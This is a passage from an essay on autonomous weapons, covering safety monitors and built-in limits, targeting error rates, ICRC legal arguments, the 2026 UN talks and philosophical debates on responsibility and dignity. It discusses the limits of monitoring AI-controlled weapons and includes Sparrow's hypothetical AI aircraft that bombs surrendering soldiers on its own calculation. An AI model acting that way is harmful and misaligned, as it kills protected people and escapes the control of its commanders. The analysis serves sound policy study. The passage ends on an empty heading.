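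The dogfights also left out most of what makes combat confusing. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a military test pilot, points out that VISTA does not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 adapted for such tests, with a pilot on board to monitor it. The programme's manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said many hard questions remained about how far commanders could trust combat AI.

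### What a monitor can measure

Auto GCAS works because the danger it prevents has a physical definition. Instruments can measure the height, speed and position that determine whether the aircraft will hit the ground. Engineers can write h(x) for a minimum altitude, a distance from another aircraft or a boundary on a map. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) develops monitors for the last two and tests collision avoidance in a detailed simulation of an X-62A flown by a neural network.

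A monitor that stops a drone from attacking civilians would need an h(x) that falls below zero whenever the target is a civilian, but no instrument measures whether someone is a civilian. A camera records shapes and colours, and a heat sensor records temperature. Civilian status depends on facts such as whether the person belongs to an armed force and what they are doing, which may not be visible. The engineers could train a second neural network to judge the pictures, but that network would be as hard to verify as the one it was supposed to check.

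A second network could still reduce mistakes. If each network mistakes one civilian in 20 for a fighter, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one civilian in 400. But if both learned from similar pictures and one mistakes a plumber carrying a pipe for a fighter, the other probably will too, and the share of civilians that both get wrong could stay close to one in 20.

Physical measurements can also be wrong, and an enemy can falsify satellite navigation signals. But engineers can often calculate how large the error could be and leave a margin for it. Suppose a drone loses satellite signals and its possible position error grows by ten metres each minute. After 20 minutes the error could be 200 metres, so the monitor would keep the drone 200 metres inside its boundary. This would reduce an area one kilometre wide to a usable 600 metres, but the drone would not cross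 the boundary. Engineers cannot leave a similar margin for a mistake about whether someone is a civilian, because that mistake cannot be measured as a distance.

### Limits on area, time, targets and attacks

JSP 936 requires limits on a system's behaviour, partly because they make its risks easier to quantify. Legal proposals for autonomous weapons also call for such limits, but engineers are interested in what each limit can guarantee.

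A limit on area guarantees that the weapon will not attack outside a boundary, provided that it locates itself correctly, but does not guarantee the safety of people inside. It also creates a military disadvantage, because enemies who learn where the boundary is can move outside it and wait there. The limit can also conflict with other safety rules. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft might cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground. If the aircraft fires at its targets from a distance, engineers could let it cross but lock its weapons while it is outside. A loitering drone needs a wider margin because the drone itself is the weapon.

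Limits on duration are easier to enforce, since an onboard clock can end attacks at the deadline without an outside signal. The protection this gives depends on how quickly the scene changes. Suppose one civilian enters an empty area every ten minutes on average, at random. The chance that nobody enters is about 61% over five minutes but only 14% over twenty. Short limits are expensive, because an army that wants to cover the area for six hours needs 18 drones if each can operate for only 20 minutes. The army also has to decide what happens to an armed drone when its time runs out, because one that lands in a field could injure whoever finds it.

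Whether a limit on target type can be enforced depends on the type. A weapon can be built to attack only objects that emit a certain radar signal or fly above a certain speed, because instruments can measure both. That would exclude pedestrians completely, but it would not show whose radar it was, and an enemy could escape by switching the radar off. "Tanks only" is a weaker limit if a neural network recognises the tanks from pictures, because the limit is then only as reliable as the network. "Fighters only" is weaker still, because the difference between a fighter and a civilian may not be visible in the picture.

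An army can enforce a maximum number of attacks with a simple counter. If the maximum is three, the weapon can make at most three mistaken attacks before a person reviews what happened, even if its software has misidentified every target. This limit is valuable because a low average error rate can hide clusters of failures. But it does not make any single attack more accurate, and one explosion can kill many people. On a ship's gun, a limit could be disastrous. If the limit were five and eight missiles arrived, the gun would stop with three still on the way. A limit on each weapon also does little to restrain a large force, since 500 drones that can each attack once can still make 500 mistakes. A shared limit would need radio links that an enemy may jam.

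The limits work best together and in places where misidentifying a target would do little harm. A weapon that can attack only large, fast objects over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes has few opportunities to hit a civilian, even if its recognition software is poor. In an inhabited street, a drone can stay within all four limits and still attack a civilian, because that person may be inside the permitted area at the permitted time and the drone may not have used up its three permitted attacks.

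### No worse than what it replaces

A safety case for that street would need a different argument, and JSP 936 offers one. Where AI complements or replaces existing software or human decisions, teams must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning no worse in overall performance. The directive illustrates this with route planning rather than targeting.

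The argument has moral force. If officers misidentify one target in 10 and software misidentifies one in 25, rejecting the software because it is imperfect could lead to more deaths. The standard is also realistic, since all soldiers make mistakes.

Air forces can compare pilots who have Auto GCAS with pilots who do not because they know when an F-16 hits the ground, investigate why, and can count the flights that ended safely. JSP 936 gives no equivalent figure for how often people misidentify targets, and individual disasters cannot supply one. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. This shows that people make such mistakes, but calculating a rate also requires the number of aircraft that crews identified correctly and the number of mistakes that nobody discovered.

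An army could compare officers' errors with the software's by showing both the same recorded scenes, after investigators had established who was in them. This test would leave out the pressure of battle. It might also make the officers look worse than they are, because they couldn't call a nearby patrol or wait for a clearer view. A ministry that adopts software without any such measurement is assuming how its errors compare with those of officers.

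An overall error figure can also hide a change in who is harmed. Suppose people make ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions, five against their own troops and five against civilians. New software makes eight in the same number of decisions, one against the army's own troops and seven against civilians. The total falls, but the army gets all the benefit and civilians are worse off. A fair comparison would have to count the two kinds separately.

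### More decisions, more mistakes

Software may also change how many decisions an army makes. Suppose officers approve 50 strikes a day and get 10% of them wrong, which makes five mistaken strikes. With software they approve 500 a day and get only 4% wrong. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but there are now 20 mistaken strikes a day. To keep the number at five, the army would have to reduce the error rate to 1% or approve no more than 125 strikes a day.

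Correct strikes can also kill bystanders. The army in this example now makes 480 correct strikes a day, up from 45, so civilian deaths could rise even if the software stopped making mistakes.

Supporters of the software can reply that the total harm depends on what the extra strikes replace. Suppose each mistaken strike kills two civilians, so that the officers' mistakes killed ten people a day and the new system's mistakes kill 40. If the 450 extra strikes replace an artillery bombardment that was killing 50 civilians a day, daily civilian deaths fall from 60 to 40, but if they hit targets the army would otherwise have left alone, deaths rise from ten to 40.

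This reply is sound, but it needs evidence about the particular campaign. Armies often want targeting software because it lets them strike more targets, so they cannot assume that each new strike replaces a more harmful one. The claim that more strikes will save lives by shortening the war is even harder to check. In his statement to Congress about the more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran, Cameron Stanley did not estimate what US forces would have done without the software. Even a 1% error rate across those targets would mean more than 130 mistaken strikes.

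A safety case for targeting software should therefore state, along with an error rate, how many strikes a day it covers and how many mistakes in total would be tolerable. The army could then enforce the number of strikes with a counter, even though it has no instrument that can recognise a mistake. In the invented example, a limit of 125 strikes a day would keep mistakes at their old level until the software improved, but commanders would give up three-quarters of the strikes the software had made possible.

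## The law of war and weapons that select human targets

Built-in limits cannot keep a drone from attacking civilians in an inhabited street, and many critics conclude that some autonomous weapons could never comply with the law of armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law and works to protect victims of war, makes the fullest case for this conclusion in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

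The argument has three premises. First, the law requires anyone who attacks to judge people and objects in context. Second, machines cannot make these judgements reliably. Third, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon cannot make them in advance, because she does not know whom it will strike, where or when. If all three are true, nobody makes the required judgements, and the attack is unlawful.

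If the law of war requires only that attacks hit lawful targets, engineers could eventually answer the objection with a sufficiently accurate machine. The ICRC holds that the law also requires a human to determine whether an attack is lawful, though machines may carry out technical tasks in that process. On that view, even perfect recognition software would not be enough by itself, and the dispute is about how much a commander can determine before launch.

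### Four possible targets

Suppose an army sets a drone to attack anyone carrying a rifle and leaves it over a trench for six hours. After four hours, a soldier climbs out, holding his rifle away from his body. The drone's sensors may not clearly distinguish a man laying down his rifle from one about to shoulder it. States have also never agreed on a single sign of surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate.

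A soldier nearby could shout an order and see whether the man obeyed. Designers could give the drone a loudspeaker and train it to do the same, so this part of the objection concerns present techniques. But the commander would still have no surrender to assess when she launched the drone, because nobody in the trench had yet decided to surrender. She could know at most how often the drone recognises a surrender.

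The drone has six hours in which someone might surrender, whereas an artillery shell lands within a minute or two, although a gunner 20 kilometres away cannot see a raised hand either. The drone also picks out individuals, including a soldier who has just left the trench to surrender. The law forbids armies to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks that armies could break this rule by using such weapons in swarms, because the swarm would go on striking soldiers who were already out of the fight.

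A wounded fighter may be a lawful target while he is running and legally protected seconds later, when he falls unconscious. Wounded fighters might also wave their arms in pain or crawl towards the enemy's lines for help. A heat sensor would show a warm body on the ground whether the fighter was dying or taking aim. A drone programmed never to attack anyone lying down would spare the wounded, but it would also spare snipers lying in position, and enemy fighters would soon learn to lie down to avoid attack. Clearing civilians from the area would not solve this problem, because wounded and surrendering combatants would still be where the fighting is.

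A farmer who carries a rifle to protect his sheep is a civilian, and he loses his protection from attack only if he takes a direct part in hostilities, and only for as long as he does so. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He may be attacked if he is taking them to the enemy, but not if he means to keep them. Both cases could look the same on camera, so a sharper camera would not reveal his intent. A patrol could question him or ask his neighbours. If doubt remains, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to presume that he is a civilian.

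A tank in an empty desert is a much easier case. Lawyers call tanks, warships and military radars military objectives "by nature", because they contribute to the enemy's war effort wherever they are. The commander can check beforehand that nobody lives in the area, and any enemy tank the weapon finds there in the next hour will very probably be a lawful target. The software has to recognise a large vehicle but does not have to work out anyone's intentions. There is still some risk that herders will drive into the area or that the crew will climb out to surrender.

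Most other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. A bus is a lawful target while it carries troops to the front, but not when it takes children to school the next morning. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to find an enemy's converted utility trucks could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

The legal argument therefore does not rule out autonomous weapons in general, and the ICRC does not claim that it does. It has little force against the weapon that targets tanks in the desert, but is much stronger against weapons that target people, even where there are no civilians.

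### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, disputes the premise that machines cannot make these judgements. In work for the US Army from 2007 onwards, he proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. The governor works roughly as follows:

1. It compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war. If the attack breaks any of them, the robot holds its fire.
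2. It checks whether the robot's orders and rules of engagement call for an attack on this target. Without such an instruction, the robot also holds its fire.
3. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position, and looks for a combination that keeps the harm in proportion to the military need. If there is none, it blocks the attack.

Arkin's team tested the idea in a simulation based on a 2006 incident in which an American drone found Taliban fighters gathered at a cemetery. In the simulation, the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries were on its list of protected places.

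Arkin claims only that robots might eventually behave better than soldiers, not that they would be perfect. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until the enemy fires first, and it would not act out of revenge. He cites a US Army survey in Iraq in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted to unnecessarily hitting a civilian or damaging property.

This is a serious reply to anyone who compares robots with ideal soldiers. But the governor depends on facts it cannot establish. It could protect the cemetery because a map marks its location. To protect the farmer, it would need recognition software to identify him as a civilian. If the software classified him as a fighter, the governor would apply its rules correctly and let the robot kill him. A run-time monitor with no instrument for measuring civilian status has the same weakness.

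The third step is also hard because someone has to assign a value to the military advantage. A bridge that is vital at noon may have no military value an hour later, once the enemy has crossed it. Officers could set values before launch, but the robot would then be relying on judgements made before the situation changed.

Arkin has suggested narrow missions, such as finding snipers, in which the robot would face fewer kinds of people. A machine that fired only at the source of incoming shots would be much less likely to kill the farmer, but it would be a far more limited weapon than the drone over the trench.

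### What a commander can decide in advance

Another reply is that the machine never had to judge anything. The law binds states and people, and the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts, included this point in its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). A hand grenade cannot tell a soldier from a child, and soldiers comply with the law by choosing where to throw it. Commanders could likewise comply by sending an autonomous weapon into the desert and keeping it away from markets.

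The ICRC agrees that the decision to launch is always a human one, but it requires the commander to ensure that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. She must also allow for any change in circumstances she could reasonably foresee. She can come close to meeting this requirement with the tank, but with the trench she would have to be sure that nobody would surrender at any point in six hours.

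Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly object that no commander has this much certainty about artillery. The law requires feasible precautions, and a soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not usually commit a war crime. But an error that the army has already measured is different from one soldier's unexpected mistake. If trials showed that the drone attacked one surrendering soldier in ten, a commander who launched it over a collapsing enemy unit would know roughly what to expect. The proportionality rule would not excuse her, because it permits some harm to bystanders but not attacks on people who have surrendered. No treaty sets an error rate above which the launch itself becomes unlawful.

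Lawyers also disagree about what counts as one attack. Suppose an army launches ten loitering weapons at an air-defence network, and one destroys a minor radar beside a block of flats, killing twelve residents. The deaths may look excessive when weighed against the loss of that radar, but not against the military advantage of the whole operation, which let the army's bombers through. The ICRC accepts the wider comparison when the strikes belong to one limited operation of this kind. It rejects the comparison for unrelated strikes that merely come from the same weapon, since an army could otherwise use its successes to offset almost any civilian deaths.

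The duty to take precautions also creates a problem for the commander's defenders, because it includes calling off an unlawful attack and so continues after launch. An army might say that it cannot feasibly cancel an attack when the weapon acts too fast or has lost its radio link. The ICRC answers that the choice of weapon cannot excuse the failure to cancel. If a slower weapon with a human operator was available and would have endangered fewer civilians, the commander may have been legally required to use it instead.

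### What a weapons review can examine

Governments that oppose new rules often cite the legal reviews they already carry out. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States also reviews its weapons, although it is not a party to the protocol.

The reviewing lawyers first check whether a treaty already bans the weapon, as with chemical weapons. They then consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that soldiers cannot aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. They judge the weapon in its normal or expected use, so a commander can still use a weapon unlawfully after it passes review.

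Lawyers reviewing a rifle can study the ammunition and watch it hit a target. For a weapon that has learned to recognise targets, they can examine the training data, sensors, description of permitted targets, built-in limits and test results, but they cannot read the rule it uses to pick a target. Trials without errors can show that its error rate is below a certain level under test conditions. The lawyers then have to decide whether that level is low enough.

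The ICRC says that a weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable for such a review to work. Predictability is clearly necessary. The case for explainability is weaker, since soldiers have always used equipment they could not explain, and a weapon might behave consistently without anyone knowing why. But test results no longer reliably show how a weapon will behave once the enemy starts looking for ways to trick it, and lawyers who know what the software responds to can at least ask which tricks might work.

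Weapons that keep learning after launch are the hardest to review. If a weapon changes how it selects targets during an attack, it is no longer the weapon that the lawyers examined, and the ICRC considers that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC also wants a new review whenever an update between missions affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. A weapon retrained every week might then need weekly legal reviews as well as weekly tests. The GGE on LAWS draft would have had states review modifications that significantly affect target selection. The US delegate said at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the experts had not had time to agree on when and how to review modified systems, according to a machine transcript published by the United Nations as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

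Reviews are most useful when lawyers attach conditions. They might approve the drone for use against tanks in open country but not against people in towns. Each state reviews its own weapons, though, and Article 36 does not oblige it to publish the results. States also disagree about what the existing law requires, so two careful teams of lawyers could reach opposite conclusions about the same drone.

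### The Red Cross position

The ICRC wants states to settle these disagreements in a treaty. The position it adopted in May 2021, and has repeated since, has three parts:

1. **A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.** This covers weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.
2. **A ban on autonomous weapons that target people.** It covers weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons", in the words of the ICRC.
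3. **Restrictions on all the others.** States would combine limits on targets (for example, only military objectives by nature), on duration, area and scale, and on the situations of use (for example, only where there are no civilians). People would have to be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and switch it off.

The ICRC's legal analysis excludes decision-support systems such as Maven and weapons that lock on to a target chosen beforehand. The proposed rules would therefore not cover a drone that keeps flying towards a lorry its pilot has marked. The ban on targeting people would also allow attacks that kill people, such as an autonomous weapon destroying a tank with its crew inside, because the tank rather than the crew triggers the attack.

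If designers made a weapon whose effects commanders could understand and predict, the ban on unpredictable weapons would not apply to it, and nobody would have to amend the treaty. This also addresses the British ministry's worry that early limits go out of date. But states would argue about the word "sufficiently", much as they now argue about the existing law.

The ban on targeting people would continue however good the software became, but some of the ICRC's reasons for it concern present techniques. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations. This is a judgement about likely systems, and it leaves open that a better one might exist. If software could recognise surrender as well as an experienced sergeant does, this reason for the ban would be much weaker.

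Other reasons for the ban would still apply if the software improved. The ICRC bases the ban partly on ethics, including the dignity-based claim that a machine process should not replace a human decision to kill. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that police forces, which human rights law allows to use force only as a last resort, might adopt such weapons, and that criminals and armed groups might acquire them. More accurate weapons would probably appeal more to all of these groups. But rifles can also be misused, so the risk of misuse cannot justify a ban on its own. A permanent ban needs either the ethical argument or the claim that no commander can assess people before the weapon has found them.

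### Mines and blinding lasers

The ICRC proposes to ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A mine is a crude autonomous weapon. After a soldier lays it and leaves, it can kill an enemy soldier or, years after the war, a child who steps on it.

States first tried to make mines safer. A 1996 agreement required armies to fence and monitor many minefields, and it set technical standards for mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. At least 90% of these mines had to destroy themselves within 30 days. They also needed a backup that would shut them down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days.

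Self-destruct mechanisms protected a child who crossed the field ten years later, but not one who crossed it on the third day, because the mine still could not distinguish a child from a soldier. In 1997 a large majority of states gave up on design remedies and banned all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. The United States had asked for an exception for some self-destructing mines and stayed out of the treaty when the others refused. Mines that explode only on a soldier's command remained legal, as did anti-vehicle mines.

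The comparison supports the critics on one point, since a time limit on a drone has the same weakness as one on a mine. But a mine cannot distinguish between people at all, while a drone with a camera can to some extent, and may improve. So although self-destructing mines failed to satisfy most governments, this is weak evidence that every design remedy for drones will fail.

A ban on drones that target people would also be harder to check than a ban on anti-personnel mines. An anti-vehicle mine usually needs the weight of a vehicle to set it off, which an inspector can check by examining the fuse. A drone that targets tanks might need only new software to target people, and both versions would look the same on the outside.

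The ICRC credits the mine treaty with a vast decrease in victims, although the major military powers never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

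These governments feared an invasion by Russia, which never joined the treaty, and decided that they needed mines to slow it down. They did not claim that mines could now spare civilians. Their withdrawals are evidence about how long a ban lasts when its members feel threatened. They show that governments that once shared the original judgement about the harm can later give military need more weight, but not that the judgement was wrong.

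Blinding lasers are a more encouraging precedent for the ICRC. In 1995 states banned laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in battle. The objection was to the injury itself, so greater accuracy would not have made the lasers more acceptable. Lasers for use against equipment remained legal. The ICRC hopes states will likewise ban autonomous weapons that target people before many armies depend on them.

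It may already be late for that, if a drone did kill three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026 with no human involvement. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who said in November that there was no evidence such weapons were in use. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, reports that activists believed armies had used them in a few places. Outsiders can rarely tell from a wreck whether a person chose the target, so the experts and activists may be relying on the same limited evidence.

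### The negotiations of 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on the elements of a possible agreement, and adopted its report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026.

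The experts agreed for the first time on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with an adjustable level of human involvement would therefore count even when its operator had set it to ask for approval. Much as the US directive does, the chair also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses.

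According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version does not mention ethics, design and development, or the four qualities that the ICRC considered essential for preventing indiscriminate attacks: predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The July draft already lacked a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature, and the ICRC had unsuccessfully asked for both before the final session.

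Even so, the text gave supporters of a treaty a starting point. Seven countries, led in public by Brazil and including Austria and Mexico, proposed that the convention's Review Conference in November open negotiations on binding rules. More than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty there, according to a Stop Killer Robots count reported by Anews. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

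The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and told them to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thoni, explained that the members settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

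The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal for binding rules, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. Russia had argued in September, according to the United Nations transcript, that existing law is fully applicable and that there is no convincing case for preventive bans. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. The US delegate argued that the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply. IBTimes UK reported that in November the United States proposed non-binding guidelines that would take five years to draft.

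Other governments had narrower concerns. India did not want rules that stigmatised new technology or held back legitimate research, and noted that states face different threats. Türkiye said that human control should not mean constant direct control, and that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

The claim that existing law is enough is less persuasive because states disagree about what that law requires, even about what a white flag means. The possibility that autonomous weapons will reduce harm is a better reason for caution about a ban, but it applies mainly to weapons whose effects commanders can predict, which the ICRC would restrict rather than prohibit. It is a poor reason to remove the references to predictability and reliability, because an army would need evidence of both to prove its weapons safer than soldiers.

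Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September that parallel talks could deepen the divisions. A treaty agreed there would also not bind states that refused to join, and several of the states most opposed to a treaty are developing the weapons.

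## Responsibility and dignity

Many legal objections to autonomous weapons would weaken if machines became better at recognising civilians and surrendering soldiers. Some philosophers object even to a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. They argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for its killings, that letting a machine choose whom to kill violates human dignity, or that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons.

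### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not misidentified them. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial here. His argument is roughly this:

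1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, because a machine that learns from experience may make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because her orders influence the machine's choices without determining them.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
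5. There is no other plausible candidate, so armies should not use the weapon.

Sparrow gives a moral and a practical reason for the first premise. He argues that an army that lets nobody answer for a killing treats its enemies like vermin, and that the dead soldiers' families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The practical reason, in his view, is that courts cannot enforce the law of war without someone to prosecute. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, including anti-personnel mines.

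Better engineering would not help with the fourth premise. A court could dismantle a guilty robot, but Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that mattered morally. If it did, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to be held responsible for them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They see no doubt that Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for killings by the children whom the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. Likewise, someone who lets a learner driver drive alone is negligent. A commander who sends out a machine that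 she knows may bomb prisoners would therefore be responsible if it did.

That reply works if the commander knew or should have known of the danger, but it is less convincing if years of trials had given her no reason to expect it. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman nevertheless argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon.

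Sparrow's argument also applies to fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. It concerns future machines that form and revise their own goals. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it sometimes hits the wrong people, he grants that using it may be much like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who accepts the risk of a stray shell is responsible for the deaths. The ship's gun and probably the homing drones in use today fall into this second category.

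Michael Robillard doubts that even those machines would create a gap. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins report in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that he thinks a weapon makes no real decisions and only carries out conditional orders that people programmed into it, so its designers are responsible. This argument applies better to a weapon whose firing rule an engineer wrote than to one with learned software, whose designers may not know what rule it follows.

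### A strike within the approved conditions

Suppose an army approves a drone to attack armed soldiers in an evacuated valley. Trials suggest that it will attack about one civilian for every 100 soldiers, and the reviewers accept that rate. The commander checks that the valley is clear of civilians and sends the drone out for an hour. It kills a woman who has come back for her dog, even though the engineers, the reviewers and the commander all followed the rules.

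Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for such a death, but deny that this makes the weapon wrong. They compare the weapon to a bridge. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, or because a driver took a seven-ton lorry across it despite a five-ton limit, someone is to blame. If it collapses because of rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because building a stronger bridge would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

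Public authorities would set the drone's required reliability, engineers would have to achieve it, and commanders would have to use the drone only under the approved conditions. Even if they all did so, the army could still owe the woman's family compensation. Simpson and Müller make the same point about a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. The company may be right to sell it and still have to compensate those patients.

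The bridge comparison has an obvious weakness. People who cross a bridge choose to use it and benefit from it, but the woman in the valley did not agree to the drone and did not want the enemy to win. Simpson and Müller reply that she benefits if the drone puts her in less danger than human soldiers would have. They hold that such weapons may be used only if the risk to enemy civilians is both lower than with an all-human army and as low as the technology allows.

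Simpson and Müller use an example to show why the first condition matters. Suppose 20 million people each face a one-in-500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy reduces the risk to one in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to one in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but a million people are in greater danger for the sake of the rest. Another policy removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the other 10 million. Expected deaths fall to ten and nobody is worse off, although the benefits are unequal. Simpson and Müller think robots could change risks as the second policy does, removing the danger to the army's own soldiers and reducing it for enemy civilians.

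This is a good answer if both conditions hold. But, as with targeting software, an army that attacked much more often could fail the first condition even if each attack was more accurate. The comparison with human soldiers also assumes that the war would have happened anyway. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, warns that governments may go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. If a government starts a war because it has the drones, they have made the woman in the valley less safe, however accurate they are.

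### When assigned responsibility is deserved

An army can also decide in advance who will answer for a weapon. A general might sign a statement accepting responsibility for everything a drone does, whatever the cause. If the drone killed a woman, her family would then know whom to hold to account, and a court might have someone to try. The British Ministry of Defence has named officers for responsible AI, but they do not answer for individual systems.

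Whether the general deserves the blame depends on what she knew and what she could have done. If she had read the trial results and could have refused the launch or chosen a smaller area, but went ahead for the military advantage, she knowingly risked other people's lives. If she signed because the post required it and could not have stopped the launch, her responsibility is only nominal. Sparrow thinks an army that punished an officer for what she could not control would meet its duty to its enemies by treating her unjustly.

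Nominal responsibility can still be useful. Simpson and Müller point out that the law sometimes makes people liable for harm without implying moral fault. An army could use the same principle to pay the woman's family without a long search for a culprit. Having to pay would also give generals a reason to read the trial results before signing. But such liability doesn't satisfy Sparrow's first premise, which requires moral as well as legal responsibility.

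Skerker and colleagues raise a different problem for that premise. They find it hard to see why it would matter that nobody could answer for a weapon's mistakes if the weapon never made any. Sparrow can reply that someone should answer for lawful killings too, because the people killed were still owed a reason. That reply makes his argument depend on respect for the enemy rather than on the need to punish war crimes.

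Some design changes can make it fairer to hold a commander responsible. She can better judge the risk she is accepting if the weapon's software doesn't change, its time limit is short and its trials are realistic. More sophisticated autonomy makes it less fair to hold her responsible if it makes the weapon's behavior harder to foresee.

Sparrow also applied his argument to decision-support systems. He described a fighter pilot whose computer labels other aircraft as friendly or hostile, and asked whether the pilot could still be held responsible for a death caused by a wrong label. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes a modern version. A commander has 90 seconds to decide on a strike that an ally's software recommends with a confidence of 0.94, and his legal officer has 30 seconds to advise him. The commander did not build the software and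 cannot fully audit it, but he is responsible for the strike under Australian law.

The article suggests that commanders repeat the software's confidence score, model and data source aloud before approving a strike, and that a second officer check strikes above a certain level of expected civilian harm. Reading out the score creates a record of what the commander knew, but does not help him find out whether the software is right. The second officer helps only if she has other evidence to consult. In decision support, the gap comes from a lack of time and independent evidence, which an army can often do something about. If it cannot, the commander's approval makes him formally responsible, but it is hardly fair to hold him responsible.

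### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, objected to machines that kill people even lawfully. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes his view that using unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement is an "affront to human dignity". The argument, in a form that also covers war, is roughly this:

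1. To respect the person it kills, an army must leave the decision to someone who can grasp what a human life is.
2. No machine can grasp this.
3. With an autonomous weapon, a machine decides who dies.
4. The weapon therefore kills people without respecting them, even when they are lawful targets.

Human Rights Watch adds that algorithms reduce people to data points. Asaro argues that people cannot legitimately delegate the authority to start using lethal force, and that a human must judge whether it is justified in "each and every case". He would apply this principle to police officers, border guards and prison guards as well as soldiers.

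The argument is strongest in policing, which Heyns was discussing. Police may kill only as a last resort, and a suspect who surrenders can explain himself and have a trial. In war, a soldier may attack enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers, without giving them a hearing. Some states have nevertheless used Heyns's reasoning in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Supporters therefore have to explain what soldiers lose when autonomous weapons are used against them that they don't already lose in ordinary war.

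### Shells, mines and heat-seeking missiles

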